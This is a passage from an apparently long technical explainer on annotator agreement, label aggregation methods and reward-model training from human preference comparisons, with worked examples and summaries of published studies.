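Agreement depends heavily on the items being compared, so the figures are not a ranking of the annotators' skill. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model, and about 80% when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. That gap is as large as most of the differences in the table. The organizers of the story comparisons deliberately made them difficult by keeping only those on which language models disagreed.

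For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose its main annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, yet these annotators agreed with one another less often than an unscreened group did. The two groups may not have judged equally difficult pairs of responses.

Some published coefficients are much higher because they describe ratings by groups of annotators rather than individual choices. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, reports alphas of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. These compare two groups of annotators who rated answers one at a time, and the researchers converted the ratings into preferences afterwards. Combining annotators' ratings can raise reliability considerably. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's grades, while a similar coefficient for a whole panel's average grades was 0.802.

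### Where the 63% figure comes from

In Anthropic's 2022 project, the company's researchers agreed with crowd workers about 63% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better. Phan cites this figure for agreement among experts, but it does not measure how often two experts, or two crowd workers, agree with each other.

The comparison used about 320 pairs, so chance alone could have shifted the agreement figure by five percentage points in either direction. The researchers also suspected that these pairs were unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted the crowd workers' choices several percentage points less accurately on these pairs than on the full test set. They called the agreement poor compared with OpenAI's results. They had selected crowd workers for the quality of their writing and conversations, had not tested how well the workers chose between answers, and did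 not expect them to do much fact-checking.

Experts could agree with each other far more often than the 63% rate between researchers and crowd workers. Suppose each pair has one better answer, which researchers identify 90% of the time and crowd workers 66% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a researcher and a crowd worker will agree about 63% of the time, but two researchers will agree 82% of the time. The 63% figure therefore isn't evidence of what pipelines lose when they discard disagreement between experts.

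### Other ways to check labels

Gold questions are items with known answers, mixed in with the ordinary ones. They test accuracy directly, but only on questions someone has already settled, and a wrong answer key penalizes the best annotators. Short tests are also unreliable. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, an annotator who is right 75% of the time passes about half the time, while one who is right 90% of the time fails about 7% of the time.

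Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads them can answer. They remove careless annotators but don't make the others agree. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used such checks when 468 crowd workers rated how well chatbot responses supported users' control over their own lives. Even so, alpha between each person's ratings and the average of the others' ratings was only 0.32.

Repeat items reveal unstable answers but miss any mistake that an annotator makes every time. After finding that people often reversed slight preferences, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on pairs that people had rated much better or much worse, which left 291 of 673 preferences. The model's 72.8% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles close calls, which made up more than half of the preferences people had expressed.

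In expert adjudication, a specialist or a discussion settles disputed items. After discussion, the OpenAI researchers' agreement on summaries rose from 65–80% to about 95%. They may have pointed out errors to one another, or the more persuasive person may have won. Adjudication usually covers only disputed items, so it misses errors that everyone agreed on.

Time logs can reveal annotators who answer faster than anyone could read, but not those who take their time and lack the necessary knowledge, or those who copy answers from a chatbot at a believable pace.

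A model can look for labels that seem inconsistent with the rest of the data. It will tend to miss errors that annotators make consistently, because those look normal, and it may flag unusual but reasonable opinions. Klie and colleagues recommend that people check every suggested correction. Using several models doesn't remove the problem. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of preferences, well above the rate for people, but that agreement could come from shared biases.

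Inspecting a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate, provided the inspectors are better judges than the annotators. The team that built TACRED, a dataset about relationships between people and organizations, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% had wrong labels. A later team checked every item and found 23.9%. Sampling error for 300 items is only about three percentage points, so the two teams must have differed in what they noticed or what they counted as an error. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, and suggest at least 500 items, but a larger sample would not have removed that difference.

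### Trial training runs

A lab can also train a model on a batch of labels and see whether the model improves, which is what the lab ultimately cares about. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labs hope to see a visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week of a contract for comparisons. A team whose training setup is not ready may see no improvement even if the data are good.

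Wang and colleagues use earlier results of this kind to argue that some public datasets are too noisy. On a test of choosing between a good answer and a great one, where guessing would score 50%, reward models trained on any of three older datasets, including Anthropic's, scored at most 60%. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The labels may explain much of this gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the chatbots that wrote the answers.

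The test itself can give misleading results. Wang and colleagues later stopped using this benchmark, RewardBench, partly because correct and incorrect mathematics answers were formatted differently. GPT-4's labels also determined the right answer for some of the difficult chat questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. A trial run measures how well a batch prepares a model for a particular test, so the result also depends on that test's labels.

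*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a better-controlled design. The researchers drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons, each with a different level of agreement, from one collection of summaries and trained a reward model on each set. This keeps the task and the number of comparisons the same, but the design can't fully separate the effect of bad labels from that of difficult items, because people disagree more when two summaries are about equally good.

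### Separating noise from signal

Kraus and Kroll propose deciding what disagreement means before measuring it. They define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and signal as differences that come from people's own experiences and beliefs. Which of these to expect depends on the task:

- Some tasks ask for something anyone can observe, such as how many times the name Susan appears in a document. Disagreement is noise.
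- Others have clear guidelines but real borderline cases, such as saying what a blurry photograph shows. Some disagreement is reasonable.
- Others depend on personal judgment, such as whether a sentence is sexist. Much of the disagreement is signal, and no single label is correct.

A team runs a small pilot and examines each disagreement to see whether it came from a mistake, an unclear instruction or a personal view. The team corrects the mistakes and clarifies the instructions. For tasks that depend on personal views, it recruits a sample of the people who will use the product and compares the model's output with the spread of their answers instead of a single label.

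Kraus and Kroll warn against forcing agreement on such tasks. In one study they recount, researchers refined their definition of television violence until annotators agreed closely. The refined definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

The researchers applied their approach to the two programs that screened questions for the workplace chatbot. They picked 50 questions that only the stricter program had flagged, and asked 80 people whether answering each one required an opinion or a value judgment. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21, but the answers to most questions leaned towards yes, so the researchers chose the stricter program.

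This example supports the choice less than it seems. The participants never said whether the chatbot should refuse to answer, and someone might want an answer to a question that calls for an opinion. The researchers also averaged the responses to each question and did not investigate how much of the disagreement was noise. Their method is a useful guide to what teams should look for, but labeling a task "subjective" doesn't show that any particular disagreement reflects a belief.

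### What dataset makers do in practice

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which used human annotators. They rated quality management as excellent in about 25% of these, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%.

| Practice | Share of papers with human annotators |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement | 52% |
| Checking labels in a separate step | 41% |
| Running a pilot study | 22% |
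| Training annotators | 18% |
| Estimating the error rate | 18% |
| Using gold questions | 9% |

About half of the papers that measured agreement gave a number without interpreting it, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Most of the Krippendorff's alpha values were below 0.667. Among datasets labeled by people, 34% used majority voting to combine the labels and 14% had someone decide each case, but for 46% the method was not clearly reported.

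These counts cover only what papers reported, and a team may have run a pilot without mentioning it. The sample ends in 2022 and favors popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues expect it to look better than the field as a whole. One researcher assigned all the ratings, so agreement on debatable judgments such as "subpar" could not be measured. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a newer study of how papers describe their annotators, had people code papers independently and then settle their differences. They agreed 79.2% of the time, with an alpha of 0.585, which suggests that readers can interpret even these details differently.

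### The case against consensus

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that the usual quality measures are part of the problem. They ran a keyword search on 30,897 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences on AI, language and human-computer interaction, which left 3,043. Reviewers kept 489 of these after reading titles and abstracts, and 346 after reading the full texts. Three researchers then grouped the 346 papers by theme.

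One review concludes that majority voting silences minorities on subjects such as hate speech and safety, and that measuring agreement with kappa and alpha gives teams an incentive to remove people who disagree. Workers who fear losing pay add to the effect by guessing what the client wants. One study in the review found that changing the makeup of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. About 73% of the reviewed papers focused on North America, Europe and similar settings.

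The HelpSteer filters show that the concern about agreement scores is justified, since excluding people can produce high agreement. But annotators also agree when they all know the answer.

Munir and colleagues list 21 papers in support of their theme about majority voting but don't count how many of the 346 papers they reviewed used it, so their review can't show how common the problem is. Klie and colleagues' figure of 34% is better evidence on that point. Munir and colleagues' search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which favor papers already critical of standard practice. They also report no measure of how consistently the three researchers assigned papers to themes. Researchers who use this kind of interpretive analysis often reject such measures on principle, but without one, readers can't tell whether another team would have found the same themes. Only 29 of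 the papers were mainly about RLHF or AI alignment, so most of the evidence concerns other kinds of annotation.

Some tasks, however, have a correct answer. If one annotator counts the name Susan four times and another counts it five times, storing both answers as perspectives would only preserve a mistake. Munir and colleagues largely limit their claim to subjective subjects, so it is compatible with this. One of their own examples even ends in consensus. Annotators in a conflict zone disagreed about 71% of hate speech cases, and local experts could resolve them only by discussing the context.

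A task with a correct answer needs a single final label, but a vote among annotators is a poor way to find it when the answer can be checked against an outside source, such as a list of drug interactions.

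## Combining judgments into one signal

Teams can't look up the answer to every item, and some questions have nothing to look up. They need an aggregation rule, which turns several judgments on one item into one training signal. Suppose three people choose the safer of two chatbot answers about taking ibuprofen with lithium. A pharmacist, who is right about such questions 90% of the time, picks answer A. Two students, who are each right 60% of the time, pick answer B. Four common rules turn these votes into four different signals:

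| Rule | What the model in training receives |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | B |
| Dawid and Skene's algorithm | A with 80% probability, B with 20% |
| Soft label | 33% for A, 67% for B |
| Annotator-level model | Pharmacist: A, first student: B, second student: B |

### Majority vote

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give a formula for the accuracy of a majority. It covers an odd number of voters, 2N + 1, who are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently:

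P(majority is right) = Σ C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1−p)^i

The sum runs over i, the number of wrong votes, from 0 to N, and C(2N+1, i) counts the ways to choose which judges are wrong. For three judges who are each right 75% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.42, and the probability that exactly two are right is also 0.42, so the majority is right 84% of the time.

| Accuracy of each judge | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
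|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

Extra votes help most when judges are fairly good but not excellent, and each added pair of votes helps less than the one before. If judges are wrong more often than right, voting makes the result worse. Coyne accepts this kind of reasoning as a defense of majority labels for factual questions, which is a separate issue from whether a majority has any authority.

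A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. The pharmacist would be right 90% of the time, while a majority vote among the pharmacist and the two students would be right 79% of the time.

### More votes or more items

A team that can pay for 3,000 votes could collect three on each of 1,000 items or one on each of 3,000. If judges are right 75% of the time on balanced yes/no questions, three votes on three different items carry 0.57 bits of information in total. Three votes on the same item carry 0.45 bits if the team keeps the full count and 0.37 if it keeps only the majority answer. Labeling more items therefore seems better, provided that new items cost nothing and the learning program can make full use of noisy labels.

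Sheng and colleagues compared collecting more votes on existing items with labeling new ones. They randomly flipped correct labels in 12 datasets and trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, on the results. For a mushroom dataset, they treated new items as free. When labels were right only 60% of the time and the training set already had 100 mushrooms, more votes on those 100 helped more than new mushrooms with one vote each. When labels were right 80% of the time and the training set had only 50 mushrooms, new ones helped more. Repeated votes are thus most useful when labels are poor and the training set already has a fair variety of items.

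If obtaining an item costs three times as much as a vote, an item with one vote costs four units and an item with five votes costs eight, so the same budget buys half as many items with five votes each. When labels were right 60% of the time, the five-vote plan did better on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

When annotators compare chatbot answers, the judgments usually cost more than the answers. A model writes both answers for very little money, but an expert may need hours to read them, so a second vote on the same pair costs nearly as much as generating and judging a new pair. This may be a good reason to collect only one judgment per pair, as the InstructGPT team did.

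A team can collect more votes for some items than for others. Sheng and colleagues found that collecting extra votes wherever annotators were split eventually did worse than spreading votes evenly. If each vote is right 60% of the time, a count of 600 to 400 leaves practically no doubt about the answer, while three identical votes still have a 23% chance of being wrong. The program that selected items by how split their votes were kept adding votes to items like the first and collected no more for items like the second.

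A better method calculated the probability that the current majority was wrong and combined it with the trained model's uncertainty about the item. Average accuracy across the 12 datasets was 79.5% with this method and 73.7% with evenly spread votes. But the simulated errors were independent and equally common on every item. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so further votes on those items would probably be less informative than the simulation suggests.

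### Estimating who is reliable

If a team knew how accurate each annotator was, it could give the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate accuracy without an answer key. They were working on patient records, where the true answer to a question may not be available.

The algorithm needs starting values, such as the majority answers. As the documentation of the annotation company Toloka explains, it then alternates between two steps:

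1. Estimate how probable each answer is for every item, using the annotators' votes, their estimated error rates, and how common each answer is overall.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates again, treating those probabilities as the truth.

Each annotator's error rates form a table that gives the probability of each possible response for each true answer. If an annotator often approves dangerous advice but rarely rejects safe advice, the table records these as two separate error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

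For the question about lithium, suppose the algorithm has estimated accuracies of 0.9 for the pharmacist and 0.6 for each student. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the first step gives

odds of A to B = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 9 × 4/9 = 4

The odds are 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 80%, even though B won the vote. In the second step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the pharmacist and 0.2 for each student, which slightly changes their estimated accuracies. With accuracies like these, the pharmacist's answer would outweigh the opposite answer from five students, but not from six.

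The result assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If the two students had learned from the same outdated textbook, they would agree with each other on many items. The algorithm could then rate the students as accurate and the pharmacist as careless.

The algorithm also assumes that every item has one true answer. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 1,120 Twitter posts about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labeled every post for hate speech. Whenever all three immigrants disagreed with all three others, the immigrants were the ones who labeled the post hateful. On those posts, the algorithm would have to treat one group as mistaken. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy. The objection is strong when the labels are meant to record what people find hateful, but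 it doesn't apply when they record whether two drugs are safe together.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of annotators who gave each answer. Training usually compares it with the model's prediction through a quantity called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ q(k) × ln p(k)

Here q(k) is the share of annotators who gave answer k, and p(k) is the probability that the model assigns to it. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. With a majority label, q is 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else. Suppose three of five annotators call a post offensive:

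| Model's probability of "offensive" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.23 |

When 60% of annotators choose a label, training on the majority label lowers the loss as the model's predicted probability for that label rises toward 100%. Training on a soft label, which records the actual split, gives the lowest loss when the model predicts 60%.

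The loss on a soft label equals the average loss on the five individual votes. A pipeline that trains on every vote as its own example therefore gets the same benefit without calculating any shares. Sheng and colleagues similarly trained on weighted copies of each item, one for each answer the item had received. This worked at least as well as majority voting on every dataset when labels were right 60% of the time, but had no advantage when they were right 80% of the time.

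An answer's share of the votes is different from its probability of being correct. For the lithium question, A has 33% of the votes, but Dawid and Skene's algorithm gives it an 80% probability of being correct. A model can be trained on either number with the same loss, so the choice depends on the developer's goal. Predicting how people would vote requires the vote share, while giving safe advice requires the probability.

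### Models of individual annotators and juries

An annotator-level model predicts what a particular person would answer. Its loss adds up over every label that exists:

loss = −Σ ln p(the answer person a gave to item i, given item i and person a)

A model can be trained to predict each annotator's labels separately. One common design processes the text in the same way for everyone and then has a separate final layer for each person. The loss includes only the labels that annotators gave, so they don't all need to label every item. Averaging the predictions for all annotators produces a soft label, even for items that only a few of them saw.

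Jury learning, the 2022 method that Coyne cites as an example of authority, adds no information loss of its own. The developer specifies a jury after training, such as nine women and three men, and can change it without retraining the model. The program draws annotators who fit, predicts their answers and combines them. Women gave the joke about "blind kids" an average offense rating of 2.2 out of 5, and men gave it 0.17. If the predictions were right, a jury of nine women and three men would rate it about 1.7, and a jury of three women and nine men would rate it about 0.7.

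These jurors are predictions, however, and the model may have little data on the people they represent. One dataset in the 2023 competition has more than 50,000 labels from more than 800 people, or roughly 60 each. When a person has given few labels, the model has to rely on labels from people who seem similar, and it may replace an unusual view with a typical one.

### When disagreement improves a model

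The Learning with Disagreements competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025, invited teams to build models that predict how annotators' answers split. For the first competition, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 12*, 2021) trained the same model on majority labels and on soft labels for each of four tasks. They measured how often the model chose the correct answer (F1, higher is better) and how closely its probabilities matched the annotators' answers (cross-entropy, lower is better).

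| Task | F1, majority labels | F1, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of words in Twitter posts | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| Whether a phrase refers to something already mentioned | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Outdoor photographs | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.83 | 1.69 |
| Small pictures of animals and vehicles | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.61 | 1.05 |

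Soft labels gave the best results on both measures in every task. This is unsurprising for cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes the false confidence that majority labels encourage. The improvement in F1 is more interesting because these tasks have correct answers. Soft labels may help here by showing which mistakes are understandable. If a few people take a blurry cat for a dog, the model can learn from their votes that the picture resembles both.

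Model quality mattered at least as much as the labels. The only outside team to enter the final round used majority labels for the small pictures, a stronger image model and a better training method. It reached an F1 of 0.769, while the organizers reached 0.698 with soft labels.

*Learning from Disagreement*, a broader comparison by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, found that soft labels did best when a large dataset had many judgments per item from good annotators. Under those conditions, soft labels beat even the labels that experts had settled on. Under other conditions, using soft labels together with expert labels generally gave the most correct answers. The ranking of methods also depended heavily on how the researchers measured success.

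The 2023 competition covered hate speech, sexism and abuse. Thirty teams entered, and nearly all of them trained on the individual votes in some form. The two best teams used soft labels, but so did some of the worst, so the method alone did not determine a team's rank. One team that ignored disagreement ranked 13th when the organizers counted matches with the majority answer and 19th when they measured how well it predicted the split in votes.

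Modeling annotators individually did not guarantee success either. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* describes an entry that had a separate final layer for each annotator but did not beat a plain model on the competition's measure. The team still preferred its approach because it preserved minority views, though those views are useful only if the model predicts them accurately.

For the newest edition, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) asked 15 teams to predict both the split and each person's answer (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The tasks were to recognize sarcasm, irony and paraphrases, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The three best teams all predicted individuals' answers first, then combined these predictions into soft labels. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning entry, which gave a language model as many of each person's earlier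 answers as would fit. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place entry, which used a similar method with only ten earlier answers per person.

Annotators' earlier answers helped the winning model far more than age, gender or other background details, although nationality and ethnicity improved one team's smaller model. Some annotators remained hard to predict. On irony, the winning model was wrong about 28.9% of individual answers, while always guessing the most common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well these methods work for new annotators.

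Predicting annotators' labels can also mean predicting their mistakes. One of the 2025 tasks used the original labels from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, including some that the annotators later withdrew, so a system scored better if it predicted those too.

The later competitions compared ways of using disagreement but did not repeat the controlled test against majority labels. The evidence that soft labels work better than majority labels therefore comes mostly from the first competition and related experiments, which used models that are now old and small.

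### What preference comparisons hide

Keeping every vote doesn't help if the votes themselves lack the relevant information. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A instead of B, and the other 40% lose 5. If everyone chooses what is better for them, A wins 60% to 40%. Its average effect is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

If the minority lost only 0.5 each, the average would be +0.4, but the votes would be the same. More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank answers by their average benefit when annotators differ in ways the data don't record.

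Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives information about the grant a low score. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but a few low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

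The average isn't always the right goal. Using it means assuming that one person's loss can be weighed against another's gain on a common scale. It also gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. But a developer who relies on comparisons can't choose to follow the average, because it can't be calculated from them.

### Why reward models follow Borda count

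Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income, the instructions they followed or a passing mood. They prove that, with hidden context, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others.

If every pair of answers appears equally often and the model is flexible enough, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict each answer's actual average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average must get the higher score.

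Suppose a chatbot can give a blunt, gentle or evasive answer to a medical question. Sixty percent of annotators rank the blunt answer first, the gentle one second and the evasive one third. The other 40% rank the gentle answer first, the evasive one second and the blunt one third.

| Answer | Against blunt | Against gentle | Against evasive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
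| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle answer gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the blunt one. If the evasive answer had not been in the data, the blunt one would have scored highest. The outputs a team includes can therefore change which of two others the reward model scores higher. Xing's example, in which the second-best answer gets the highest score, follows the same rule.

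Borda count has some merit here because nobody ranks the gentle answer last. It roughly reflects how strongly a person prefers an answer by counting how many others they rank below it. But it can't distinguish a last-place answer that would mildly annoy someone from one that would deprive a student of a college education.

Annotators can also influence the result by lying. If the 60% falsely ranked the gentle answer below the evasive one, the gentle answer's average would fall to 40%, the evasive answer's would rise to 50%, and their favorite would win with 60%. Paid contractors who see a few random pairs have little reason to do this, but an organized group of users might.

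The theorem describes an ideal case. Real datasets have only a few answers to each prompt and seldom compare every pair equally often, so the reward model has to generalize. Hidden context can also be harmless. If annotators' judgments vary randomly by similar amounts for every answer, the resulting order generally matches the average benefit.

### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer:

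P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each choice annotators made. If A's average score is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people will choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%.

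The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's comparison data from 2022. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response for half of the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model's input did not include which criterion they had used. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model was trained only on the helpfulness half, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness half. With the halves combined, this fell to 53%, so the method detected that information was missing.

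They then used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response and how often it picked the more helpful response to ordinary requests. The last two rows use a second version of the method, which gives each of several fixed scores a probability.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response |
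|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the lowest 1% of its range, which penalizes a response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. Learning the range alone did not help. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

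However, a model that avoids anything with a wide range may avoid every answer that people disagree about, including useful ones. It would probably reject answer A in the earlier example whether the minority lost 5 or 0.5, because comparisons reveal disagreement much more clearly than how much is at stake. The spread can also be hard to learn, as Zhang and colleagues found with similar models.

### Reward models for several groups

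A pluralistic reward model gives each answer several scores, one for each person or group. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each person's or group's scores separately, so the choices of low-income and wealthy students no longer have to fit the same scores. The developer must then decide openly how to use the scores.

If the scores in the earlier example captured the true gains and losses, a majority vote would select A, while averaging the scores or protecting whoever fares worst would select B. A personalized chatbot could avoid the conflict by giving A to the people who gain from it and B to the rest. That works for information about student grants, but not for a single public rule about what a chatbot may say.

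Separate scores don't fully capture how much an answer matters to people. If every low-income student prefers the answer that mentions the Pell Grant, the team can infer from the formula only that the gap between the answers is large, not whether the worse answer would lead to a large loss or a ruinous one. To find out, the team would have to ask people how much the answer matters to them, and then decide whether one person's "very much" equals another's.

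The 2025 competition suggests that a system can learn something about a person from as few as ten earlier answers, but its tasks involved labeling short texts, not choosing between chatbot responses. A new user may not have given any answers. A personal reward model would also learn noise from people whose scores are as unstable as some that Ghafouri and colleagues found, so a team should first check that each person's scores are stable.

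### Filtering out disagreement

Some teams avoid choosing between rules by dropping items on which annotators disagree. With three independent judges who are each right 75% of the time, keeping only the unanimous items raises label accuracy from 84% to 96% but discards 56% of the items. Most of the discarded majority labels would have been right, so keeping those items at a lower weight would lose less information.

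Filtering also changes what the data are about. In the largest dataset of the 2023 competition, annotators agreed completely on 42% of the posts, partly because the researchers had looked for posts that would divide people. In the Brexit dataset, many of the posts that split the two groups completely had hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists. A filter for agreement would remove these posts first, but a hate speech detector trained on the rest would still have to judge similar posts once in use.

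### What to record

Even a team that needs only one label per item today may want to analyze the votes differently later. What it can do then depends on what it kept:

| What the team discards | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Individual votes | Build soft labels or calculate another agreement coefficient |
| Codes that link each vote to an annotator | Estimate a person's accuracy, compare their repeated answers, or remove the work of someone who secretly used a chatbot |
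| Annotators' backgrounds | Compare groups or reweight the answers to match a population |
| Guideline versions | Separate a change in annotators' views from a change in the rules, or find the labels that a corrected rule affects |
| Filtered items | Find out whether the filter removed mistakes or minority views |

The pattern in the Brexit data is visible only because the researchers recorded who belonged to which group. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data because they knew which question each annotator had answered. Changing the guidelines during a project, as the InstructGPT team did, can have the same effect as asking two different questions. If nobody stores the guideline version with each label, the revision becomes hidden context.

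Keeping everything about annotators can put their privacy at risk. Their answers can reveal their politics, religion or experience of abuse, and an employer or government might use this against them. Removing names may not protect them in a small group. Three people labeled one of the 2023 datasets for sexism, and its description identifies them as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. Anyone who knows who worked on the project could probably tell whose answers are whose.

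With a random code for each annotator, a team can run most of the analyses in the table without storing names or backgrounds. It can use new codes for each project to make it harder to combine a person's answers across projects. If it collects background details, it can keep them in a separate file with restricted access, use broad categories such as age bands, and delete the file after the analysis. The winning team in 2025 gained little from such details once it had a person's earlier answers, so a team that only wants better predictions may not need to collect them. Background details are still necessary for checking whether a group's views are missing. Guideline versions contain no personal information, so privacy is no reason to discard them.

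## How label quality affects the trained model

Some labels will be wrong however carefully a team combines them. The effect on the trained model depends partly on how many are wrong, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Random errors and distortion

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how vaccines work. Answer A is short and correct, and answer B is long and contains a mistake. 70% of careful annotators prefer A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this means A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

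Now suppose a software fault reverses 20% of the labels at random. Out of every 100 labels, 14 of the 70 for A become votes for B, and 6 of the 30 for B become votes for A. A is left with 62 votes. If f is the fraction of labels reversed, then

measured share − 50% = (1 − 2f) × (true share − 50%)

As long as f is below one half, the measured preference is too weak but points the right way.

In a third case, the software works but annotators have a habit of favoring the longer answer, which adds a constant 1.2 to B's score. This is enough to reverse the result:

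| | Share choosing A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 62% | 0.49 |
| Bonus of 1.2 for the longer answer | 41% | −0.35 |

If labels are flipped at random, collecting more comparisons still makes the team more certain that A is better. It needs nearly three times as many to be as sure as it would be without the flips, and the measured gap between the answers stays too small. If annotators habitually favor longer answers, more comparisons instead make the team more certain of the wrong result, that B is better.

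### What happens when researchers flip labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparison data after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. In a small model (86 million parameters), flipping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. In a larger model (2 billion), halving the gap took 33%. Flipping a small share of the labels hardly changed accuracy on new pairs. In the small model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and was still above 61% with 30% flipped.

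An earlier study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), found the same pattern on other datasets. The reward models' accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

Both results roughly match the formula's predictions. For close comparisons, the gap should halve when 25% of the labels are flipped, which lies between Wu's two figures. Accuracy should fall much less because it depends only on which answer scores higher. Wu warns that teams could miss badly corrupted labels because accuracy stays stable. The concern is fair, but a smaller gap does limited harm if the answers are still ranked correctly, because a developer can compensate by optimizing harder.

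Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less this selection helped. With half of them flipped, it was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores for its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels, so the test measures agreement with those labels and not whether people would like the answers.

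The unaltered labels in the "0%" condition contain errors too. When 50 crowd workers judged pairs from the same dataset for Wu, they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. If every pair had one correct answer and both groups were equally accurate, each would be right about 67% of the time. Differences in taste probably explain some of the disagreement.

In the same experiment, Wu sometimes asked people to justify their choice while showing them the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This is evidence that people can invent the reasons they write, which matters for proposals such as Phan's. It doesn't show that their labels were wrong, because the swap happened after they had chosen.

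Errors did more damage when they fell on pairs with close scores. Wu also ran two tests that reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by score gap instead of at random. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps changed 23% of the small model's preferences. Reversing the closest pairs changed 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random (44%). People are also more likely to change their minds about close pairs, as the participants in the memory study did, so real errors may do more harm than the random flips suggest.

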